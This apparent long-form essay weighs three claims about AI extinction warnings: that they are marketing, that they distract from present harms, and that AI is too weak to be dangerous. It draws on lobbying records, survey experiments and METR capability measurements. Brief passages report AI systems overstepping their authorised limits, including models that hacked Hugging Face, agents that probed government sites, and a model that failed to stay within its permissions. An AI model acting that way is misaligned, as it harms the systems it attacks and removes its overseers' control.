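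The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 contained neither the amendment nor earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who reviewed the paper for Time. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had written the paper at the request of policymakers and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

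Altman could answer the charge of hypocrisy by saying that he wanted licences for the most powerful systems and that GPT-3 was not one of them. That answer is consistent, but it also suits him, because the strictest rules would fall mainly on products he was not yet selling.

The documents also fit poorly with the marketing charge, because even if the companies' lobbying amounted to regulatory capture, it relied on reassurance. OpenAI tried to shape this law by telling officials that its product was safe. Microsoft and Google had similarly lobbied for the heaviest duties to fall on whoever puts AI to a risky use, rather than on the often larger companies that build it.

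OpenAI has also appealed to fear of China in its lobbying. Fortune (2025) reported that the company told the Trump administration that China probably had access to the same training data and was "unlikely to respect" other countries' copyright rules, which would put American labs at a disadvantage. Altman appeared before the Senate again two months later, and The Washington Post reported that he now thought it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies release powerful AI. He no longer seemed to want the agency he had asked for in 2023, which Congress had not created.

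### David Sacks and Anthropic

The most prominent accusation of regulatory capture came from the right. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had also worked on the GPT-2 announcement, published an essay describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

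Sacks supplied the premise about regulation that Evans had left out, but he drew a very different conclusion from it. He wanted fewer restraints on AI companies, whereas the comedians mostly complain about companies that nobody restrains.

Sacks's accusation is easier to test than most because Anthropic had supported a specific law, California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), the company's chief executive wrote that the law exempts firms with annual revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, so the law bound Anthropic and its biggest competitors while sparing the start-ups that Sacks said he was worried about. *Reid Hoffman rallies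 behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) noted that no other major AI laboratory had backed the law.

This doesn't fully clear Anthropic, which was already publishing a safety policy and so had little to change under a law requiring one. Sacks also objects to regulation that doesn't yet exist. By August 2026, he had left his White House post and was warning that a federal AI agency would be "a DMV for AI" (the DMV is where Americans queue for driving licences), with new models waiting in line for testing. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, granted that large firms usually find rules easier to follow than small ones do, but noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though it regulates them.

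Sacks has a better case on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 Google and OpenAI joined dozens of others in signing a letter on the subject, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was left defending a business model that all three companies depend on. Amodei said he had never called for a ban. According to Quartz (2026), he wanted tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on "distillation", in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Anthropic had accused Alibaba of doing this to its models on a huge scale. A crackdown would protect Anthropic's revenue whether or not it made anyone safer, so the proposal deserves suspicion. But the argument for it is about foreign competitors and hostile governments, and doesn't depend on any claim about human extinction.

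Nearly everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", is a partner at a firm that has invested in the company. Sacks made his career in venture capital, which does better when start-ups face fewer rules.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in other people's software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It would have let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than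 40 other organisations, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. It offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay.

Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reported that Altman compared Anthropic's promotion of Mythos to telling people that you have built a bomb and will sell them a shelter for $100 million. He had faced the same accusation of fear-based marketing for three years. On the left, Naureckas (2026), in *The AI Mythos*, endorsed the view of the Ringer's Brian Phillips that the industry had made wildly overwrought claims from the beginning, many of them about how destructive its products could be.

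Some critics were more specific. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus wrote that the test had been much easier than a real attack and that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he concluded. He had reached roughly the same conclusion about Altman's Senate testimony. AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* quotes the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI. She complained that Anthropic had given no false-positive rate and no comparison with existing security tools, and that withholding the model had prevented independent experts from checking the company's claims. Her objection is the strongest of these because it identifies what evidence is missing.

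Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos and found that it succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73 per cent of the time. No model could complete those tasks before April 2025. But the systems Mythos attacked had almost no defences, and Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the result to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else", and said many of his colleagues thought Mythos was about what they had expected.

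People also disagree about whether withholding the model cost Anthropic anything. The podcast host Rob Wiblin argued that the company was holding back a product that could bring in hundreds of billions of dollars a year. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that Wiblin had not explained where this figure came from, and that Anthropic might be building excitement for an unfinished model before going public.

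In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI item, the model was identical to the restricted Mythos 5 except that it would not answer questions about subjects such as security and biology, and it cost twice as much as the company's previous flagship. The release is consistent with both an attempt to build anticipation and Anthropic's statement in April that it hoped to release such models once it had better safeguards.

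The publicity also had a downside. PRmoment's *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk*, written for the public relations trade, said the announcement gained the company an advantage while increasing its "regulatory exposure", and noted that the EU was reportedly in talks with Anthropic about the model. Kahn mentions that the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5 in June. He doesn't say that the company's warnings prompted this, but governments may well treat a model as a weapon if its developer tells them it is something like one.

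### Old warnings and new lobbying

Some warnings about losing control of AI are older than the companies that might now profit from them. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should at some stage expect machines to take control. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted that a machine cleverer than any person would design still better ones. He said it would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Steve Omohundro's paper "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also came out before OpenAI was founded in 2015.

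Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He was then running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. The timing makes it harder to believe that he invented the fear to sell ChatGPT, though he may have found it useful later. His statement also raises the question of why someone who believed this would go on to build the technology, which the marketing accusation tends to obscure.

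Marketing also doesn't easily explain why professors signed the extinction statement. Some have had industry money or jobs, and a scientist may enjoy hearing that his field could decide the fate of the world. But Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger, which seems unlikely if his purpose was to advertise Google's products.

Many AI companies oppose new AI rules, which they would presumably encourage if they expected frightened governments to write them in the companies' favour. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill aimed at catastrophic risks, and the governor vetoed it. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against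 strict AI regulation. One of the first politicians it opposed was Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety bill in New York.

Anthropic again took the opposite side. CNBC reported in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to a group supporting candidates who want safeguards on AI. So the charge doesn't describe a strategy the whole industry shares. A critic could reply that much of the industry wants one weak national law to override stricter state laws, which would be a form of regulatory capture. But supporters of such a law mostly argue for it by warning about China and a patchwork of state rules, and fear of extinction would tend to produce a stronger law than they want.

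### Pauses and a shelved release

Merchant argued in 2023 that a company that really feared its product would not sell it to everyone. In 2026 OpenAI did hold back some training and a planned release. Kahn reports that it paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that the company stopped training its latest models again in September. Later that month, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

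Delays like these are expensive for a company racing its competitors, so they are decent evidence that companies take some dangers seriously. They are much weaker evidence that anyone in charge expects extinction, because OpenAI was responding to things its models had done, and a firm that cared only about lawsuits and angry customers might have done the same.

Critics can reply that a pause is publicity too, since it suggests a model so powerful that its makers had to stop. The timing of OpenAI's previous release gives them some support. In August OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, the model before the shelved one, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own safety framework. AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) announced its release on 3 September. OpenAI had added restrictions in the meantime, but a cynic would say that the warning helped advertise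 the model.

The same reply works even better against the White House accord of 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies agreed on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it, so the companies gave up almost nothing by signing.

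But this reply, taken too far, makes the charge impossible to test. If selling a dangerous model proves that a company doesn't believe its own warnings, and withholding one proves that it is advertising, nothing the company does can count in its favour. Critics should be able to say what a sincere company would do differently. For example, it might give up revenue for long enough to hurt its business, or let outsiders check its claims. The shelved release meets this standard fairly well, especially because the public learned of it from a newspaper report, although companies do sometimes brief newspapers. Mythos Preview meets it less well, for Khlaaf's reason, and the accord meets it badly.

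### Whether investors pay for fear

Extinction warnings work as marketing only if they lead someone to buy something. The timing of Anthropic's growth fits this theory. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, a month after the Mythos announcement. By August, its annualized revenue was $65 billion, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg figures that Kahn repeats. But the same report attributes the growth partly to strong demand for Anthropic's coding tools, and programmers would pay for a good coding tool whether or not its maker had warned about extinction.

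Critics in these disputes have offered timing and conjecture. Better evidence might be an investor who said that a warning had persuaded him, or a comparison of firms that give warnings with similar firms that don't. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes a good example of exaggeration, OpenAI's published account of GPT-4's behaviour, which left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped to produce it. But the article explains why a company would make its product sound scarier than it is only by saying that this is "perhaps" the best advertising money can't buy. Martin told Scientific American that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity", which may be true but doesn't show that they profit from it.

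Companies can raise money without extinction warnings. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, became the world's most valuable company while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed talk of doom. The comparison is loose, because Nvidia sells to laboratories that do give warnings.

At least one investor thinks the warnings hurt AI companies. Gavin Baker complained in August 2026 that Amodei was increasing public hostility to AI, which had helped stir up opposition to data centres and was making business difficult for AI companies. Amodei replied, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), that the hostility came mainly from decades of distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. Neither man offered figures, and Amodei had an obvious interest in denying that he was to blame. Still, Baker's complaint suggests that not everyone who invests in AI finds talk of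 catastrophe attractive.

### What a motive can tell a listener

Critics who call the warnings marketing often treat three claims as one: that executives don't believe their own warnings, that the warnings help their companies, and that the warnings are false. The evidence on sincerity is mixed and varies by executive. There is good evidence that the warnings attract attention, but nobody in these disputes has shown that they raise valuations, and the companies' lobbying mostly doesn't rely on fear of extinction. Even if critics proved that executives were insincere and that their companies profited, they would still have to show that the warnings were false.

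Swire may be right that the Mythos Preview announcement was a triumph of public relations, but OpenBSD still had a security hole that its maintainers had to patch. He also observed that people who sell computer security have good reason to emphasise the worst that could happen, but that incentive doesn't mean hackers don't exist.

A speaker's motives affect how strong his warning is as evidence. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real. An executive who benefits from attention would warn of it 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't. Out of 1,000 such situations, the danger is real in 100, and the executive warns in 80 of them. It isn't real in the other 900, and he warns in 540 of those. He is therefore right in 80 of his 620 warnings, so hearing one should raise the listener's estimate from 10 per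 cent to about 13.

Suppose instead that the speaker is a cautious professor with nothing to sell, who would give a warning with probability 0.5 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it weren't. She gives 50 correct warnings and 90 false ones, so hearing her should raise the listener's estimate that the danger is real to about 36 per cent. She speaks up less often than the executive even when the danger is real, but her warning is stronger evidence because she rarely warns when there is no danger. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 5 for her and only 1.3 for him.

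| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Listener's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who benefits from attention | 0.8 | 0.6 | 13% |
| Professor with nothing to sell | 0.5 | 0.1 | 36% |
| Professor who relies on companies' claims | 0.5 | 0.3 | 16% |
| Executive who warns regardless | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10% |

All of these probabilities are invented, including the 10 per cent starting point. The last row shows the most the marketing charge can achieve by itself. If an executive would say the same thing whether or not the danger were real, the listener learns nothing from him and should stay at 10 per cent. To lower the estimate, a critic would have to show that the executive is *more* likely to warn when there is no danger, or produce separate evidence about the technology. When Conover tells viewers that the fear is "bullshit", he is relying on his view that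 the technology is broken, and his argument about motives adds very little.

The third row represents criti-hype. A professor who relies on company announcements will raise more false alarms than one who studies the problem herself, so her warnings deserve less attention. The number of signatories can mislead for a similar reason. Two professors who reached their conclusions separately would bring the listener's estimate to about 74 per cent, but if the same book persuaded both, the second adds much less. The hundred-odd professors who signed the extinction statement had talked to one another and read many of the same people, so their signatures are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions, though stronger than one.

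Reassurance from interested parties deserves the same skepticism. In 2022, OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3 was not high risk. The company stood to save money if they believed this, and it would probably have said much the same if the risk had been high.

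## Whether the warnings draw attention from present harms

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter cited the stochastic parrots paper in support, but Bender, Gebru and their co-authors criticised the letter in a statement published on 31 March on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR (2023). They wrote that fearmongering and hype overshadowed its better recommendations, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media. They said the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms" from AI, by which they meant companies exploiting workers and taking other people's data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse," they wrote. Margaret Mitchell, one of the co-authors, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring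 active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The complaint that the warnings draw attention from present harms is partly unfair. The letter asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda, and it proposed watermarks for synthetic media, which Bender and Gebru liked. But it offered little to the workers who label data or the artists whose pictures companies had taken.

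In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (August 2023), Bender and Hanna argued that extinction warnings distract from the harm AI already does. They called wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography the real threat from AI, and also described software that managers use to underpay workers. In the Scientific American print version, titled "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction", they accused company laboratories of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

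The claim that the warnings distract regulators from present harms needs an example of something regulators neglected as a result. Bender and Hanna come closest to giving one. They say the voluntary promises that AI companies made to President Biden in summer 2023 hinted at an apocalypse instead of emphasising real harms. The promises were weak, but they included watermarking and research on bias and privacy.

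*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, divides the charge into three claims. A critic who says extinction warnings distract people by increasing hype and investment has to show that hype and investment rose, that the warnings caused the rise, and that the rise took attention away from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation for the first two, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment frightened people.

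### Three survey experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists in Zurich, tested whether the warnings draw attention from present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice.

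Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Studies 2 and 3 also asked how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be.

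The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction charge were right about readers, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of immediate harms. These are the changes that Hoes and Gilardi report:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
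|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 seriously. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines did nothing. They therefore adjusted the P-values upwards.

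After reading about existential threats, people in Study 2 thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less if they happened. This is the only fall among the seven changes, and it narrowly misses the threshold. Study 3 found no such fall, and it was the better test because participants rated every statement about immediate harms instead of one chosen at random. But Study 3 had no British participants, so it did not repeat that half of Study 2.

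The paper's title slightly overstates its results, which show no *consistent* sign of distraction. Hoes was more careful when she told the University of Zurich's news service that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". No other team seems to have published a replication.

In every group, participants thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally. People who vividly pictured the end of humanity would probably rate it worse than biased software, so some participants may not have pictured it that way.

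The experiments have other limits. Five headlines are very little exposure compared with years of news. Hoes and Gilardi also admit that their first question, about capability, may have mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, which is why they added the other two. The control group read nothing, so the experiments don't capture what readers miss when an editor drops a story about bias to make room for one about extinction, as may happen.

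Even so, the result counts against Conover's version of the charge, because Hoes and Gilardi tested people like his viewers. Bender and Hanna's charge about regulators is harder to test with a survey.

### Newspapers, grants and laws

A reader can worry about both extinction and wrongful arrests, but a Senate committee can't spend the same afternoon on both, and a foundation can't give the same million dollars to both. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a Nature editorial that had told people to stop talking about AI doomsday, asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. We can, but that doesn't show how a committee will divide its time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, likewise treats the Zurich result as evidence about individuals that leaves the question of institutions open.

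*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorts a sample of news articles from around the world by the kind of AI risk they cover. About half (50.6 per cent) were about societal risks and 7.24 per cent were about existential ones, which is evidence against the view that extinction has taken over the news. But only 1.86 per cent were about environmental risks, so a critic who cares most about data centres' use of water and electricity could fairly say that the press has its priorities wrong.

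The balance may also depend on what people read. According to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets gave misinformation a similar share of their coverage, 21.6 and 20.8 per cent. Within one category of risk, though, the right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI that could cause mass harm or extinction. Neither study shows what editors would have printed without the extinction warnings. Finding out would require tracking the same outlets from before spring 2023 to well after it.

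The limited evidence on funding doesn't favour the charge that extinction warnings draw money from work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021, and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, shortly after the extinction statement. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Whether the warnings reduced funding for research on bias also depends on whether donors to extinction research, such as Moskovitz, would otherwise have funded it or would have given the money to another cause, such as malaria nets.

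Legislation is the most important case, and the evidence is mixed. Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as testing of very powerful models. But at Britain's AI safety summit days later, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies were already working on bias and misinformation. Some legislators have accepted the distraction charge. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it added that nobody could rule out catastrophe.

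*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses a collection of more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents about AI, which researchers have scored for how fully each one covers 24 kinds of risk. Comparing those scores year by year would provide better evidence by showing whether coverage of discrimination fell as coverage of catastrophe rose. The comparison would still leave out bills that were never written for lack of time.

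### Bernie Sanders's panel

In spring 2026 the charge that extinction warnings distract from present harms divided the American left over one of its heroes, Senator Bernie Sanders. On 29 April he held a 75-minute livestreamed panel at the Capitol on AI as an existential threat. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), he said the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes" and that the Senate had had "no serious discussion" of the danger. His guests were Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and two Chinese specialists in AI governance, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan. Tegmark put the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI well above 20 per cent.

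Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the accelerationist Marc Andreessen had criticised Sanders for inviting Chinese scientists to a panel on AI. Within a week, the AI ethics researchers Bender and Hanna (2026) also criticised him in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast. They played clips of the panel and mocked them with Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University.

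Hanna mainly complained that Sanders mentioned labour and data centres only in asides. She said extinction was "taking all the other oxygen out of the room". Sanders had said that he went to work each morning expecting to hear about the survival of the human race, but didn't. Each side thinks the other has the legislators' attention. Bender answered Sanders by pointing to Schumer's forums, though most of them covered other subjects.

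Sanders is some evidence against the charge, because he doesn't seem to have given up his older causes. A few weeks before the panel, he held a press conference on AI with leaders of unions for nurses, teachers, flight attendants and car workers. Maréchal attended and thought it was "really on point", apart from a few remarks that sounded like extinction warnings. One senator is weak evidence, and he could have spent his evening with Tegmark working on wages instead. But he took up a new subject without dropping the old one, much as Hoes and Gilardi's participants did.

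Maréchal also objected that the panel talked as if the machine would be to blame, not the people who build and sell it. When people discuss nuclear weapons, she said, nobody imagines that the bombs will decide anything. Her warning about language is fair, but just before Sanders compared AI to a train, he had described its builders as the richest and most powerful people in the world.

Some of Sanders's admirers give the critics better evidence that the warnings distract from present harms than Sanders does. In the German commentary *Bernie Sanders schlägt Alarm*, Holmes grants that surveillance, lost jobs and inequality are real and important, but says that every other question is minor compared with a superintelligence that wipes out humanity. A legislator who agreed might well put off a bill on wage theft.

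Whether that would be a mistake depends on how likely the superintelligence is. A distraction draws attention to the wrong thing, so Bender and Holmes could agree on how the Senate spent its time and still disagree about which hours it wasted. Maréchal came close to saying this. Her final objection to the panel was that the risk is "made up", and if she is right, she hardly needs to argue that it is also a distraction.

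### Unions, parents and extinction campaigners

Maréchal says people at progressive charities have told her they should work with those who fear extinction, since the same policies would help with both present harms and extinction risk. She thinks this is impossible because she doesn't believe the extinction risk is real. She also says effective altruists are paying for congressional campaigns, fellowships and think tanks, and worries that this money makes it easier for people in Washington to find reasons to join them.

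But groups can support the same law for different reasons. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, supported SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic AI risks that the governor vetoed. Hanna cites the same bill as her example of warnings drawing attention from present harms, saying it "foreclosed" policy on discrimination, labour protections and transparency about data. She gives no evidence, and at least two of these were not foreclosed. In the month of the veto, the governor signed a law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data and another that protects performers from contracts giving away their digital likeness. A bill on discrimination by automated systems did stall that year, but business groups had fought it, and nobody has shown that SB 1047 caused it to fail.

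A larger alliance formed in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Unions, child-safety organisations and groups that worry about catastrophe lobbied against the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. These opponents had a common interest because the ban would have blocked state rules on chatbots for children as well as rules on dangerous models.

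Extinction campaigners also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not kept people mobilised for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, extinction warnings are not very effective at distracting people from present harms. On Sanders's panel, Tegmark described meeting Megan Garcia, whose son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Bender and Hanna might call this borrowing someone else's cause, but Tegmark did tell an audience that had come to hear about superintelligence about her child's death.

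Sanders has since looked for allies well beyond the left. *Bernie's Beijing Panel and the Horseshoe AI Doomers*, from the hostile newsletter Dossier, notes that he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have a bill to halt data centre construction until Congress regulates AI. Environmentalists, union members and people afraid of extinction could all support that. In September, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reported that Sanders and Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, both thought Washington too slow to restrain AI. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) announced a bipartisan meeting for senators on 16 September with Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Senators are therefore spending more time on extinction than they did in April, though it isn't clear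 whether this has taken time from other issues.

David Sirota, a former Sanders speechwriter who helped write the film *Don't Look Up*, shows that someone on the left can hold parts of both positions. In *I Challenged DON'T LOOK UP's Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI*, he told Shapira that the danger of superintelligence should be "front of mind" and that deregulating AI was insane. He also said that he was no doomer, and that he didn't trust companies' forecasts of mass unemployment because the companies were selling a story to investors.

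Some people who fear extinction now worry that other objections to AI will distract from the biggest risks. The journalist Jasmine Sun told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that AI safety researchers are split over whether a growing coalition against AI will have this effect. The coalition includes unions, environmentalists who oppose data centres, social conservatives alarmed by AI companions, and defenders of states' rights. Sun thinks some effort could be misdirected, but that a broad movement and careful policymaking can coexist. She said that between her visits to Washington in February and March, policymakers went from dismissing AI systems as "stochastic parrots" to scrambling for ideas, because their constituents were worried.

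## Whether AI is too weak to be dangerous

The policymakers who were still calling AI systems "stochastic parrots" in February 2026 didn't worry about extinction because they didn't think the technology could do very much. Conover gave his viewers the same reason in 2023, when he called AI products "barely functional". A claim about what AI can do is easier to test than one about an executive's motives, but the result can change with every new model.

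### Checking the video's claims

"A.I. is B.S." makes at least eight checkable claims about technology. The first three in the table come from Harrison Dupré, though "autocorrect" is her paraphrase. The one about Tesla comes from Jalopnik's *Adam Conover Reminds Us That Self-Driving Car Tech Probably Isn't Going Anywhere*. The other four come from ChatTube, which summarises videos by machine, so the wording isn't Conover's and may misstate his claims.

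| Claim | In spring 2023 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies oversell AI | True | Still true of many |
| AI products are "barely functional" | True of some | False of the leading models |
| Chatbots are glorified autocorrect | Roughly right about how they worked | Misleading |
| Tesla misled people about self-driving | Well supported | Still well supported |
| Fully driverless cars are a fantasy | False in parts of two cities | False in more cities |
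| Chatbots can't replace search engines | True | Partly true |
| AI can't come up with new ideas | Hard to test | Hard to defend in mathematics |
| Odd tactics easily fool AI | True | Still true of some systems |

Conover had good evidence for his criticism of Tesla. According to Jalopnik, he cited federal investigations, an engineer's admission that the company had staged its self-driving videos, and ten deaths in 2022. Federal figures from that year list ten deaths in crashes of Teslas that were using automated systems, but they don't show whether the system or the driver was at fault. If he also called driverless cars a fantasy, he was wrong, because Waymo in Phoenix and Cruise in San Francisco were already selling rides in cars without drivers. Cruise stopped in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, while Waymo has since expanded to several more cities.

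He was right about search too. Chatbots in 2023 confidently invented facts and sources. Many now look up web pages before they answer, which helps, but the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC reported in October 2025 that 45 per cent of AI assistants' answers about the news had at least one significant problem.

The claim that AI cannot produce new ideas has held up less well. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check line by line. OpenAI admits that the rest could contain errors. A sceptic can always say that a new proof only recombines old ones, but human mathematicians often do that too.

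Odd tactics did fool AI in 2023. Two months before the video, an amateur Go player beat one of the strongest Go programs in 14 of 15 games, using a strategy that would not have fooled a good human player.

"Autocorrect" is the most important claim in the table because it sounds like an explanation of why the technology must stay weak. A language model learns by predicting the next word, and it writes its answers piece by piece. But developers now also train models heavily on problems whose answers a program can check, much as the delivery company trained its system on scores. You can't predict much about what such a model's words will accomplish from the fact that it produces them one at a time, especially if some are commands to a computer.

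### METR's measurements

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has the best-known measure of how much their abilities have changed. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then give the same tasks to a model. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-4, the newest OpenAI model when Conover made his video, a horizon of about three and a half minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, reached an hour, and GPT-5, released that August, reached just over three and a half hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic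 withheld from the public that April.

These numbers partly support Conover. A program that failed half the time at three-and-a-half-minute tasks was not close to taking over anything, and calling it "barely functional" was a forgivable exaggeration. The phrase would fit poorly for a program that can do half of the tasks that take an expert two working days.

METR warns against relying on its latest figures. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current set has too few long tasks. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Even if GPT-5's figure were cut by a fifth, it would still be about 49 times GPT-4's.

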